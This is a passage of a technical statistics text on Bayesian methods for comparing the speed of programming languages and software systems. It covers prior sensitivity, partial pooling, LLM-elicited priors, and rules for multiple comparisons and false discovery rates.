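- **F# and Python.** The uniform and centred priors gave posteriors centred almost exactly on equality. The shifted prior, centred on −0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.69, gave a 73% probability that F# is faster and about 60% that it is at least 1.1 times as fast. Both collections contain tasks that each language wins.
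- **F# and Ruby.** The first two priors showed no difference. The shifted prior, centred on −0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.31, made it nearly certain that F# is at least 1.7 times as fast. The researchers took this dependence as a sign that the Rosetta Code data for the pair are inadequate and need new experiments.
- **Haskell and Python.** Again the first two priors were inconclusive. The shifted prior, centred on −0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.55, gave an 82% probability that Haskell is faster. An analyst could defend this prior on the ground that a compiled language ought to beat an interpreted one.

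None of the three priors is sceptical, so comparing them is a weak test of how much the prior matters. The centred prior is so wide that no posterior mean moved by more than 0.02 when it replaced the uniform one. The published means and 95% points allow a rough estimate of the effect of narrower centred priors. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on the signed ratio, which puts 95% of true speedups below about 1.6, about 17 of the 19 pairs would remain conclusive. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which lowers that limit to about 1.25, only 12 or 13 would. The second prior is too narrow for programming languages, since C is many times as fast as Python on most tasks. But it would suit a comparison of successive versions of one program, and a benchmark of this size would then support far fewer conclusions.

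### The shifted prior does not match its description

For F# and Ruby, the published posterior mean of −0.72 is inconsistent with the data and the published prior, which is centred on −0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.31. The Rosetta Code tasks give a mean signed ratio of −0.03. Other pairs that include F# have standard errors of about 0.15 to 0.21. The formula gives a posterior mean of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, and −0.33 with a standard error of 0.25. Even with a standard error of about 0.32, the largest that 11 signed ratios can have, the posterior mean would be −0.42.

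Working backwards from the published result gives the prior width *t* that would produce it. Let *w* be the weight of the prior in the posterior mean, which is how far the mean has moved from the data towards the prior's centre, as a fraction of the full distance. For F# and Ruby, *w* is 0.69/0.76 = 0.91. In the normal formula, the posterior standard deviation is *t*√*w*. The published percentiles imply a posterior standard deviation of 0.094, so *t* is about 0.094/√0.91 = 0.10. The same calculation works for the other two pairs whose shifted priors the paper gives, using their published probabilities of 82% and 73%.

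| Pair | Printed standard deviation | Standard deviation implied by the result | Square of the printed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F#–Ruby | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Haskell–Python | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F#–Python | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In all three cases, the implied width is close to the square of the printed one. The researchers may have given the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, to software that expects a standard deviation. The paper does not mention this, and the pattern rests on three pairs and a normal approximation, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Rerunning their published scripts and data with the printed priors would show whether this explanation is right.

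If this is right, the shifted prior was much stronger than its description. It had 91% of the weight in the posterior mean for F# and Ruby, but the printed width would give it only about 30% to 40%. With that width, the probability that F# is faster would be roughly 0.93 to 0.95, close to the cut-off. Go–Java and Python–Ruby passed the cut-off by only about 0.01 on the signed-ratio scale, so a wider prior could easily remove them too. The count of 22 is therefore the least reliable of the three.

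An earlier analysis gives another reason for caution about this outside benchmark. Furia's 2016 study, which also drew on the Benchmarks Game, estimated that Ruby was about 1.05 times as fast as F#, with a 95% credible interval from 1.0 to 1.1, and that Python was about 8 times as fast as F#. In the 2018 analysis with the shifted prior, F# was 3.6 times as fast as Ruby and probably faster than Python. The two studies used the same main data and the same outside source but reached opposite conclusions, each with a narrow posterior for F# and Ruby.

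### Finding a defensible prior

The easiest source to use is general knowledge about the size of plausible speedups, which is usually enough to choose a width. An engineer who has seen many compiler releases might know that few of them change average speed by more than 20%. This suggests a prior on the log speedup with a standard deviation of about 0.1, centred at zero so that it favours neither system. With many systems, the analyst can also use the data from all of them to set the width.

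Earlier measurements can inform the prior's direction as well as its width, if they measure the same thing. The Benchmarks Game is similar in some respects, because volunteers also wrote and refined its programs and every language ran on the same input. But its tasks are different, so there is little reason to expect the same average advantage.

Experts can also supply a prior, though they are often overconfident. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a study of priors for small regression problems, give a rule for how wrong a prior can be and still be useful. In the notation used here, a prior whose centre is off by δ gives a smaller average squared error than a flat prior if

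δ² ≤ *s*² + 2*t*².

With *s* and *t* both equal to 0.1, the prior still helps if its centre is wrong by up to 0.17 on the log scale, or about 19%. Reducing *t* to 0.05 lowers this limit to 0.12. With more tasks, *s* shrinks and the limit approaches 1.4 times *t*, so a prior that helps on ten tasks can hurt on a hundred. The rule applies to the accuracy of the estimated speedup and does not guarantee fewer wrong claims about which system is faster.

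### Discounting earlier data

Suppose the nine-task benchmark follows an earlier one with 36 tasks of equal variability, in which one system had an average log speedup of 0.20 over the other. Pooling the two in full would give the earlier benchmark four times the weight of the new one. That is right only if both sets of tasks are samples of the same kind. Zou and Liu name three established methods for giving old data less weight:

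1. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With normal data this multiplies the number of old tasks by that power, so a power of 0.25 makes 36 tasks count as nine.
2. A commensurate prior allows the true speedup to differ between the two benchmarks. The analyst adds the variance of that difference to the squared standard error of the old result, and the data can help to set its size.
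3. A robust mixture combines two priors, one based on the old data and one that is much wider. The new data then shift the probability towards whichever prior predicted them better.

The table applies these methods to the nine tasks, once with an old benchmark that favoured A and once with one that favoured B.

| Use of the old benchmark | Old result favoured A | Old result favoured B |
|---|---|---|
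| Ignored (flat prior) | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Pooled in full | above 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Power prior, power 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| Commensurate prior, benchmarks differ with standard deviation 0.3 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| Robust mixture, half power prior and half centred prior of width 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.943 |

The mixture prior gains most of the benefit of using the old results when they agree with the new ones, and loses little when they conflict. In a conflict, the weight on the old benchmark's prior falls from 50% to about 7%, because that prior gave a very low probability to an average of 0.20 in A's favour.

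A single normal prior does not adapt in this way. The posterior standard deviation, *st*/√(*s*² + *t*²), does not depend on the distance between *d* and *m*, so the posterior is just as narrow when the prior and the data contradict each other as when they agree. For F# and Ruby, for example, the data pointed to equality and the prior to a large difference, but the posterior was narrow and close to the prior.

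A simple check divides the gap between the estimate and the prior's centre by √(*s*² + *t*²), the standard deviation the gap should have if the prior is right. For the power prior that favours B, the ratio is 0.40/0.141 = 2.8. If the prior is right, a ratio at least this large in either direction has a probability of about 0.5%. An analyst who sees a ratio this large should investigate the difference between the two benchmarks before combining them. For F# and Ruby, the ratio is about 2 even with the wider printed prior, and about 3.4 with the implied one.

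### Priors from language models

Researchers have recently begun asking large language models for priors. For example, an analyst could describe two database engines and ask for the likely speedup and its uncertainty. The 2026 tests suggest that the model's estimate is sometimes useful but its stated uncertainty is not.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked several models to estimate population statistics with 95% credible intervals. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. The intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of intervals using errors on questions with known answers, corrected much of this overconfidence. Zou and Liu cite a test of eleven models in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

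Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, then fitted the regression to as few as 20 observations. They compared the results with those from the best priors centred on zero. Of four benchmarks, the language model's prior clearly helped on one, cutting the prediction error by 5.8%, helped marginally on two, and made the average error worse on the fourth. On 18 further problems, it helped on six and hurt on four. When the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned a prior centred on zero with the same width every time, so the useful information came from knowing what the features were.

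If a language model supplies the prior for a public benchmark, that prior may repeat the benchmark's own results, and combining the two would then count the same evidence twice. The model's training data probably covers the relative speed of C and Python, and may include the Rosetta Code results themselves. Zou and Liu reduced this risk by including housing data published after the models' training ended. A comparable precaution for software would be to elicit the prior for systems or tasks newer than the model.

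Asking the same model many times does not add evidence. In Zou and Liu's tests, the errors of different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across the two companies' models, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. Treating the answers as independent therefore makes the prior too narrow. Suppose a model gives the same answer 20 times, a log speedup of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one answer as the prior, the nine tasks give a probability of 0.979 that A is faster. Combining all 20 as if they were independent shrinks the prior's standard deviation to 0.11 and raises the probability to 0.996.

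Zou and Liu's remedy is to use only the model's mean and let the data set the prior's width, which is large when the data disagree with the model. In a comparison with a weak centred prior, this cut the harm from a wrong centre to a quarter. An all-or-nothing rule that either accepted or rejected the model's prior was less safe, because it accepted a harmful one. A mixture weighted by the evidence was never more than 7.5% worse than the alternative on the outside problems. But a single pair of systems gives only one estimate for judging the prior's centre, so this approach needs several comparisons to work well.

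### Reporting results under several priors

The language study advises against looking for one correct prior and recommends reporting how the results change across several. The report has to name the conclusive pairs as well as count them, because the shifted prior gives the highest total, 22 pairs against 19 and 18, but drops a pair that the uniform prior includes. Eighteen pairs are conclusive at the 95% level under all three priors, and 13 at the 99% level. A reader who distrusts the Benchmarks Game can rely on those two lists more than on any single count.

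Producing more conclusions is not a reason to prefer the shifted prior. The two collections often supported each other, as the researchers noted, but for F#–Ruby and Haskell–Ruby the conclusion comes almost entirely from the Benchmarks Game. An analyst who tries several priors and reports the one with the most conclusions has the same problem as one who runs several tests and reports the smallest p-value. Choosing a main prior before seeing the results, and giving the reason for it, avoids this problem.

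The analyst can also report how sceptical a reader would have to be to reject the conclusion. In the nine-task example, the probability that A is faster stays above 0.95 for every centred prior wider than 0.145, a width that corresponds to expecting 95% of true speedups to be below 1.33. A reader who thinks such systems usually differ by less than this should not accept the claim at the 95% level. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting results from two or three arbitrary priors, because readers can compare it with their own expectations.

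Another check is to strengthen and weaken the prior slightly, by raising it to powers above and below 1, and see how far the answer moves. Raising a normal prior to the power 2 divides its width by √2, and raising it to the power 1/2 multiplies its width by √2. For the centred prior of width 0.1, the probability moves from 0.921 to 0.876 with the stronger version and to 0.949 with the weaker one, so the result depends heavily on the prior. For the prior of width 0.5, the probability stays between 0.973 and 0.976, so the prior hardly matters. The R package priorsense, listed in the case studies for the *Bayesian Workflow book*, does this kind of analysis and also checks sensitivity to the likelihood.

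## Allowing for many comparisons in a Bayesian analysis

Furia and colleagues cite Gelman, Hill and Yajima's *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) to support their view that multiple testing is generally not an issue in Bayesian analysis. That paper's argument depends on estimating all the effects in one model, which pulls noisy estimates towards each other. It does not cover 28 separate models, because their estimates are not pulled together.

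### Whether the other 27 pairs matter

Some Bayesians would defend the separate models anyway, because the number of other questions an analyst asks does not affect a posterior probability. Selecting a pair because its result was striking does not affect it either. If the true speedups follow the prior, the analyst will be right on 98% of the pairs with a posterior probability of 0.98, even if those pairs were the most extreme of 28, because the probability already accounts for the data that made them stand out.

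Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, points out that Bayesian methods are calibrated only on average over the prior, and that analysts routinely use flat priors. Real differences between systems are rarely spread as widely as a flat prior implies. In the nine-task example, the probability that A is faster was 0.977 with a flat prior and 0.814 with a centred prior of width 0.05. If true differences do have a spread of 0.05, an analyst who uses the flat prior will pick the wrong system as faster in about 19% of pairs with this result, while expecting to do so in about 2%. More comparisons produce more of these overconfident claims.

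Furia and colleagues put the chance of a sign error at 5% or less whenever a 95% interval excludes zero. That limit also holds only on average over the prior. Their uniform prior implies that half of all language pairs differ by more than a factor of two, but they chose it to avoid favouring either language, not because they had found differences that large to be so common. The limit is therefore weak for pairs whose intervals only just exclude zero.

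Gelman later found it ironic to have written the 2009 paper and then to "spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons" (reprinted in Error Statistics, *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, 2014). A later paper by Gelman and Eric Loken argues that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when researchers set their hypothesis in advance and do not fish for results. A model can only allow for the comparisons the analyst includes in it.

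### How partial pooling raises the cut-off

Suppose that each system has a true average log time, and that these averages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ across systems. The benchmark estimates each average with standard error σ. If *d* is the observed difference between two systems, its standard error is √2 × σ, and an ordinary test would use

*z* = *d* / (√2 × σ).

Partial pooling pulls both systems towards the overall average. With τ known, the posterior mean of the difference is

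*d* × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

and its posterior standard deviation is

√2 × στ / √(σ² + τ²).

Dividing the first by the second gives *z* / √(1 + σ²/τ²). The estimate shrinks faster than its uncertainty, so the ratio is always smaller than *z*. For a probability of at least 0.975 that one system is faster, the ratio must exceed 1.96, which means

*z* > 1.96 × √(1 + σ²/τ²).

For example, suppose σ and τ are both 0.10 and two systems differ by 0.30 on the log scale. Then *z* is 2.12, and a flat prior gives a probability of 0.983. Pooling halves the estimated difference to 0.15 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.10, so the probability falls to 0.933. When τ equals σ, the cut-off for *z* is 2.77.

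This is the same calculation as for a single pair with a centred prior, except that the data from all the systems determine the prior's width. The cut-off is high when the systems barely differ, because τ is then small, and it approaches 1.96 as the differences and τ grow. Bonferroni's correction for 28 two-sided tests requires *z* above 3.12, and pooling is equally strict when τ is about 0.81σ. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so adding systems changes the cut-off only by changing the estimate of τ.

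### Sign errors with and without pooling

Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison*, proposed judging such methods by their sign errors. An analyst can claim that A is better, claim that B is better, or make no claim, and the error rate is the share of claims with the wrong sign. They found that this rate can reach 50% for ordinary significance tests. For claims based on 95% posterior intervals, it is at most 2.5% if the prior matches the true distribution of effects.

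The formulas above show how this happens. The table assumes a known τ and a cut-off at probability 0.975.

| τ relative to σ | Cut-off for *z* with pooling | Pairs claimed without pooling | Wrong sign among these | Pairs claimed with pooling | Wrong sign among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 8% | 14% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.77 | 17% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.19 | 38% | 1% | 33% | 0.6% |

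Pooling removes only about one claim in seven when τ is twice σ, but almost all claims, including many correct ones, when τ is half of σ.

The error rate depends on whether wrong-sign claims are counted as a share of all pairs or of the claims made. An uncorrected two-sided test makes a wrong-sign claim for at most 2.5% of pairs, and for about 1% in the first row of the table. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) argues that researchers often do not know the direction of an effect beforehand and can legitimately learn it from a significant result. But readers of a benchmark mostly see the claims, and in the first row one claim in seven has the wrong sign.

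Gelman and colleagues ran a simulation that also involved 28 pairs. They based it on a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools, where the estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Pooling moved all eight estimates to between 5 and 11 points. For the simulation, they drew eight true effects from a normal distribution, added noise using the study's standard errors, compared every pair, and repeated this 1,000 times.

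| Spread of true effects | Analysis | Pairs claimed | Claims with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% |

With a spread of 5 points, the separate estimates led to at least one claim in 47% of the simulated studies, and partial pooling in only 5%. However, the reported shares of separate-estimate claims with the correct sign, 63% and 86%, do not quite match the set-up. Calculating them directly from the stated spreads and standard errors gives about 80% and 93%, which still makes separate estimates less reliable than partial pooling, but by a smaller margin. The pooled claims also have the correct sign less often than the 97.5% that the cut-off implies when τ is known, probably because the model had to estimate τ from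 eight schools.

Pooling sometimes supports more claims than a corrected test. Gelman and colleagues also compared the average mathematics scores of US states, which differ by much more than their standard errors. Their pooled model supported more claims than the official analysis, which controlled the false discovery rate. Part of the increase comes from a looser rule. They accepted a claim when 950 of 1,000 posterior draws favoured one state, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

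Pooling can even strengthen claims of a difference from a fixed baseline, because it moves the estimates towards each other and not towards zero. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites, whose effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. When they split the infants by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, but none of the pooled intervals came close to it. Similarly, if seven new compilers all beat the old one by about 10%, each result makes the others more believable.

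### One model for all the running times

To pool the languages, an analyst would replace the 28 models with one. For the time that system *i* takes on task *j*, a simple version is

log time = *m* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *m* is the overall average, *aᵢ* the effect of the system, *bⱼ* the effect of the task and *eᵢⱼ* the remainder. The last three each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the standard deviation of the system effects is τ. The log speedup of A over B is B's system effect minus A's. A slow task adds the same amount to every system's log time, so its effect cancels out.

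This model cannot produce a circle like the one the separate models gave for F#, Python and Haskell. Every system has a single effect, so if A is faster than B and B is faster than C in a posterior draw, A is faster than C in that draw too.

The joint model also makes better use of incomplete data. Suppose A and B share 6 tasks, A and C share 12 others, and B and C share a further 12. A separate model for A and B uses only their 6 shared tasks. The joint model also compares them through C, by adding the log speedup of A over C to that of C over B. If every result is equally noisy, this indirect comparison provides as much evidence as another 6 shared tasks, doubling the evidence about A and B. Of the eight languages, F# would benefit most because it shares the fewest tasks with the others.

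Indirect evidence is useful only if the different sets of tasks are of the same kind. If the tasks that A shares with C are mostly sorting and those that B shares with C are mostly puzzles, C's strength at sorting distorts the comparison between A and B. The analyst can add an effect for each combination of system and task type, and give these effects their own spread. Gelman and colleagues built a similar model for eight sites and eight cognitive tests. It estimated 64 effects, pooling each with the others from the same site and with the others from the same test.

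The model treats a missing time as uninformative, which is reasonable if no volunteer wrote the program but not if the program exceeded the three-minute limit.

### Estimating the spread from eight systems

The cut-off depends on τ, and eight systems give little information about it. Even if the analyst knew all eight true averages exactly and their standard deviation equalled σ, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.66σ to 2.04σ, and the corresponding cut-offs for *z* from 3.55 down to 2.18. In practice the averages are uncertain too. For the coaching study, the most probable value of τ was zero, which would mean that coaching worked equally well in all eight schools. Gelman and colleagues therefore averaged over the plausible values of τ instead of using the most probable one.

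For the programming languages, the uncertainty about τ matters less because the differences are large. On the median task, C was 1.6 times as fast as Go and 37 times as fast as Ruby, with the other languages in between. The logarithms of these speedups, with C at zero, have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Even if the log speedup of one language over another varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 2, which is a generous allowance, σ would be about 0.26 with 30 shared tasks, a fifth of τ, and the cut-off would be 2.00. With 12 shared tasks, the cut-off would be 2.05.

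On these rough figures, pooling all eight languages would remove few of the reanalysis's conclusive pairs. The missing correction probably matters little here, but only because the languages differ so much in speed. Fitting 28 separate models to eight versions of one compiler would produce many claims that a pooled model would not support.

A single normal distribution may also describe the languages poorly. The median speedups of C over Haskell, Python and Ruby are 28, 25 and 37, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. If these three formed a separate group, the cut-off for comparing them would be about 3.2 instead of 2.0. The large τ comes mostly from the gap between the fast and slow languages, so using it for Python and Ruby pulls their estimates together too little.

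Pooling within groups would fix this, but the analyst has to define the groups before seeing the times. Grouping Haskell, Python and Ruby because their speeds were similar uses the results to set the prior. Grouping by design would put Haskell with the compiled languages and leave Python and Ruby as a group of two, far too few to estimate a spread. Gelman and colleagues say that pooling is appropriate when the analyst has no advance reason to expect one effect to be larger than another, and that the model should include any such reason. For languages, the model could have separate averages for compiled and interpreted ones, with a shared spread around both.

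### Pooling over tasks or participants

A model is called "hierarchical" or "multilevel" if it draws some of its effects from a common distribution. Those effects may not be the system effects, and only pooling over the systems helps with comparisons between systems.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, compared two classifiers on many datasets. Each dataset has its own true difference in accuracy, and these differences follow a Student *t* distribution around an overall average. The model pulls the observed difference on each dataset towards that average. If σ₀ is the spread of the true differences and σₙ is the error in measuring each one, the observed difference keeps a weight of

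*w* = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₙ²),

and the average squared error falls from σₙ² to *w*σₙ². In a simulation, pooling reduced the error from 0.00036 to 0.00017 with 5 datasets and to 0.00012 with 50.

This improves the estimate for each dataset, but it does not make the comparison of the two classifiers more cautious. In the simplified model with equal errors, the pooled estimates have the same average as the original ones. An analyst with eight classifiers would have to fit 28 such models, and none would use the results of the others. Corani and colleagues found no false claims of a difference when they simulated equivalent classifiers, but mainly because they claimed a difference only when it was probably larger than one percentage point.

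A recent study shows how easily researchers can confuse the two kinds of pooling. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two AI chatbots to rate scientific conclusions phrased in three ways. They compared seven groups, including laypeople, psychologists and each chatbot. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that multilevel models pull noisy estimates towards the overall average and so reduce false positives.

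Their model did pool the participants and the 18 conclusions, which allows for some people giving higher ratings in general and some conclusions being more believable. But they entered the groups and phrasings as fixed effects, estimating each one without a common distribution. This is equivalent to an infinite τ in the formula for the cut-off, which leaves the cut-off at 1.96. Seven groups make 21 pairs for each of the three ratings that participants gave. Peters and colleagues also preregistered their analyses, which limits the opportunity to choose comparisons afterwards but does not pool the groups. To pool them, they would have had to treat the group effects as draws from a common distribution, which is difficult to justify for five groups of people and two chatbots.

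### Pooling counts of wins

Wainer applied partial pooling to whole sets of systems using only wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in tournaments, gives each system an ability β. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* on a task is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Two systems of equal ability each have a 0.5 probability of winning, and an advantage of 1 in ability raises the stronger system's probability to 0.73. In Wainer's Bayesian version, the abilities follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the data help to determine its spread. A tie counts as half a win for each system, and a missing result counts for neither.

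Wainer compared this model with two corrected tests, using the accuracies of 16 classifiers on 132 datasets and on random subsets of them. For the model, Wainer counted a difference when the probability that one classifier had the higher ability was at least 0.95. The first test was the Nemenyi test, which compares mean ranks and includes its own correction. The second was the Wilcoxon test with Hochberg's correction, which uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value.

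| Comparison | Pairs | Claimed by the model but not by mean ranks | Claimed by the model but not by Wilcoxon | Claimed by Wilcoxon but not by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classifiers, 20 datasets, ten draws | 100 | 40 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 classifiers, 100 datasets, five draws | 50 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 classifiers, 50 datasets, ten draws | 450 | 187 | 126 | 6 |
| 16 classifiers, 132 datasets | 120 | 41 | 21 | 1 |

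Wainer concludes that the model is more powerful than the tests, but the comparison does not establish this because nobody knows which classifiers truly differ. A posterior probability cut-off of 0.95 is also looser than a two-sided significance level of 0.05, which accounts for some of the model's extra claims.

Another result suggests that many of the extra claims are overconfident. Wainer fitted the model to three of the 16 classifiers and then to all 16, using the same 20 datasets. The estimated probabilities of winning barely changed, but fitting all 16 gave more certain conclusions about which of the three was better. With corrected tests, adding classifiers makes such conclusions less certain.

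The likely cause is that the model counts the same results repeatedly. On one dataset, 16 classifiers have 16 accuracies but 120 pairwise comparisons, which the model treats as independent matches. A classifier that happens to do badly on that dataset can lose up to 15 matches for that one reason. For *k* equally good systems and *n* tasks, the model's variance for the difference between two abilities is about 8/(*kn*) before pooling, but the actual variance is 8(*k* + 1)/(3*kn*), larger by a factor of (*k* + 1)/3. The variances are equal for two systems, but with eight systems the model in effect counts each task three times, and with 16 nearly six times. Pooling does not correct for this, because the model attributes the extra variation to real differences between the systems.

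Wainer's own check on new data fits this explanation. For subsets of 10 classifiers on 50 datasets, the 90% intervals for the probability of winning contained the share of wins on ten new datasets for only 33% of pairs. Some of the shortfall from 90% is unavoidable, because a share of wins out of ten is noisy. Among pairs where the model gave one classifier at least a 90% probability of being better, its probabilities implied about 395 correct predictions, and 361 were correct. The model for log running times avoids this double counting because each running time enters the likelihood only once.

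### Adjusting the prior probability of equality

Partial pooling assumes that no two systems are exactly equal. An analyst who thinks exact equality is plausible can instead allow for many comparisons through the prior probability of equality. In 1997, Peter Westfall, Wesley Johnson and Jessica Utts used this approach to give a Bayesian interpretation of Bonferroni's correction.

Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that none of the 28 pairs differ. If the pairs were independent, each would need a prior probability of equality *p* such that

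*p*²⁸ = 0.5,

which gives *p* = 0.976. The prior odds against a difference in any one pair are therefore about 40 to 1, instead of 1 to 1 for a single pair. For a large number of pairs, the prior probability of a difference is about 0.69 divided by the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs halves it. Bonferroni's limit changes in the same way.

In the eight-task example, raising the prior probability that the systems are equal from 0.5 to 0.976 lowers the posterior probability that they differ from 0.61 to about 0.04.

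This approach can be stricter than Bonferroni. If *z* follows a normal distribution, the Bayes factor for a difference over equality is at most exp(*z*²/2), reached when the prior under the alternative puts all its probability on the observed difference. A pair that just passes the Bonferroni threshold, at *z* = 3.12, therefore has a Bayes factor of at most about 130. With prior odds of 40 to 1 against a difference, the posterior probability of a difference is then at most 0.77. A probability of 0.95 would require *z* to be at least 3.64.

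Treating the pairs as independent is convenient but not strictly correct, because independent priors give some probability to impossible combinations, such as A equal to B and B equal to C but A different from C. A consistent prior would assign a probability to each way of sorting the systems into groups of equals, and eight systems can be sorted in 4,140 ways.

The analyst also has to choose the 0.5. In 2010, James Scott and James Berger studied the related problem of choosing variables in a regression. They showed that a fixed prior probability of one half for each variable does not correct for the number of variables, but that estimating the probability from the data does. For example, suppose every share of equal pairs from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, and again treat the pairs as independent. If 27 pairs have turned out to be clearly equal, the probability that the 28th is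 also equal is 28/29, or 0.97, before looking at its data. If all 27 clearly differ, it is 1/29, or 0.03. Benjamini-Hochberg adapts to the data in a similar way.

The choice between partial pooling and a prior probability of equality depends on whether exact equality is plausible. Gelman and colleagues accept that effects can be exactly zero in genetics but doubt that they are in social science, and they would not start from equality between states or schools.

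## Deciding which differences to report

Under any prior, pooled or not, the analysis gives the probability that one system in a pair is faster than the other. Readers usually want a list of differences, so the analyst still needs a rule for deciding which probabilities justify a claim.

### A cut-off for each pair

The simplest rule is to claim a difference whenever its probability reaches a fixed cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong claim is than no claim. Benavoli and colleagues assign a loss of 20 to a wrong claim and 1 to making no claim. A claim with probability *p* then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 only if *p* is above 0.95. In general, if the loss from a wrong claim is *c* times the loss from no claim, the cut-off is 1 − 1/*c*.

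| Cost of a wrong claim, relative to no claim | Cut-off | Expected sign errors in 22 claims exactly at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

A team choosing a library that it could replace in an afternoon might accept a cut-off of 0.75, while a team about to rewrite a large service might want 0.99. *A Bayesian model selection approach for identifying differentially expressed transcripts*, a 2014 paper on gene activity, penalizes missed differences instead of every undecided pair. The cut-off is then *c*/(*c* + 1), where *c* is the penalty for a false claim divided by the penalty for a missed difference, so 0.95 corresponds to a false claim being penalized 19 times as heavily as a missed difference.

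The last column of the table is the sum of the error probabilities. A claim with probability 0.95 has a 0.05 chance of being a sign error, so 22 such claims contain 1.1 sign errors on average. This average, like the average number of false claims among 28 tests, is the same whether or not the claims are independent.

In practice, most reported differences have probabilities well above the cut-off. Of the 22 differences found in the language study with the shifted prior, 18 had a probability of at least 0.99 and the other four at least 0.95. If the model and the prior are right, the expected number of sign errors is therefore at most 18 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.38. The same calculation gives at most 0.35 for the 19 differences found with the uniform prior.

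### Controlling the error rate of the whole list

An analyst can limit the average error probability of the whole list of reported differences instead of judging each pair separately. To do this, the analyst sorts the pairs from highest to lowest probability and, starting from the top, reports the longest list for which the average of 1 minus the probability stays within a target such as 5%.

| Pair | Probability | Error probability | Running total | Running average |
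|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.078 |

Limiting the average error probability to 5% allows four claims, while requiring a posterior probability of at least 0.95 for each pair allows only three. The fourth passes because the first three have error probabilities low enough to keep the average within 5%. The 0.95 cut-off never allows more claims than the average rule, since claims that each have an error probability of at most 5% cannot average more than 5%. The 2014 gene study found that the cut-off gave error rates well below the target but sometimes missed many real differences.

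Muller, Parmigiani and Rice (2006), in *FDR and Bayesian Multiple Comparisons Rules*, derived a rule of this kind as the best decision under a loss function that limits the share of false claims. They describe it as a variation of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that uses ordered posterior probabilities instead of ordered p-values. Wen (2018), in *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control*, explains that the Bayesian rate is the expected share of false claims given the observed data, while the frequentist rate, which Benjamini-Hochberg controls, is an average over repeated experiments. If the Bayesian rate is at most 5% for every data set, the frequentist rate is too.

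A false discovery usually means a claimed difference between two systems that are exactly equal. Exact equality has zero probability under a flat prior, so the relevant error is getting the sign wrong. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, defines the "local false sign rate" as the probability of getting the sign wrong if forced to choose one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.95 that B is faster, 0.03 that the systems are equal and 0.02 that A is faster. The probability that a claim for B is a false discovery is 0.03, but its false sign rate is 0.05, because the claim has the wrong sign if the systems are equal or if A is faster. The running averages in the table are Stephens's s-values, each of which is the expected share of sign errors among a claim and all the stronger ones.

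The false discovery rate has a Bayesian interpretation even when the analyst calculates only p-values. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, considered the expected share of false claims in studies that make at least one claim. If each pair has the same prior probability π₀ of being equal and the tests are independent, this share is the posterior probability that a pair is equal, given that its test was significant:

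π₀ × (significance level) / [π₀ × (significance level) + (1 − π₀) × power].

With a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.5, the expected share of false claims among the significant differences is 9% if half of the pairs are equal and 29% if 80% are. Storey warns against reading the ordinary false discovery rate as this share. If a procedure keeps that rate at 10% but only half of the studies make any claims, the share of false claims in those studies could be as high as 20%.

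### When the list rule claims too much

List-level control can be lenient. Converting the 28 Wilcoxon p-values from the language study to approximate flat-prior probabilities (1 minus half the p-value) and applying a 5% target gives 26 claims, compared with 15 under Benjamini-Hochberg. The last of the 26 is the difference between F# and Ruby, which has a p-value of 0.695 and a probability of only 0.65.

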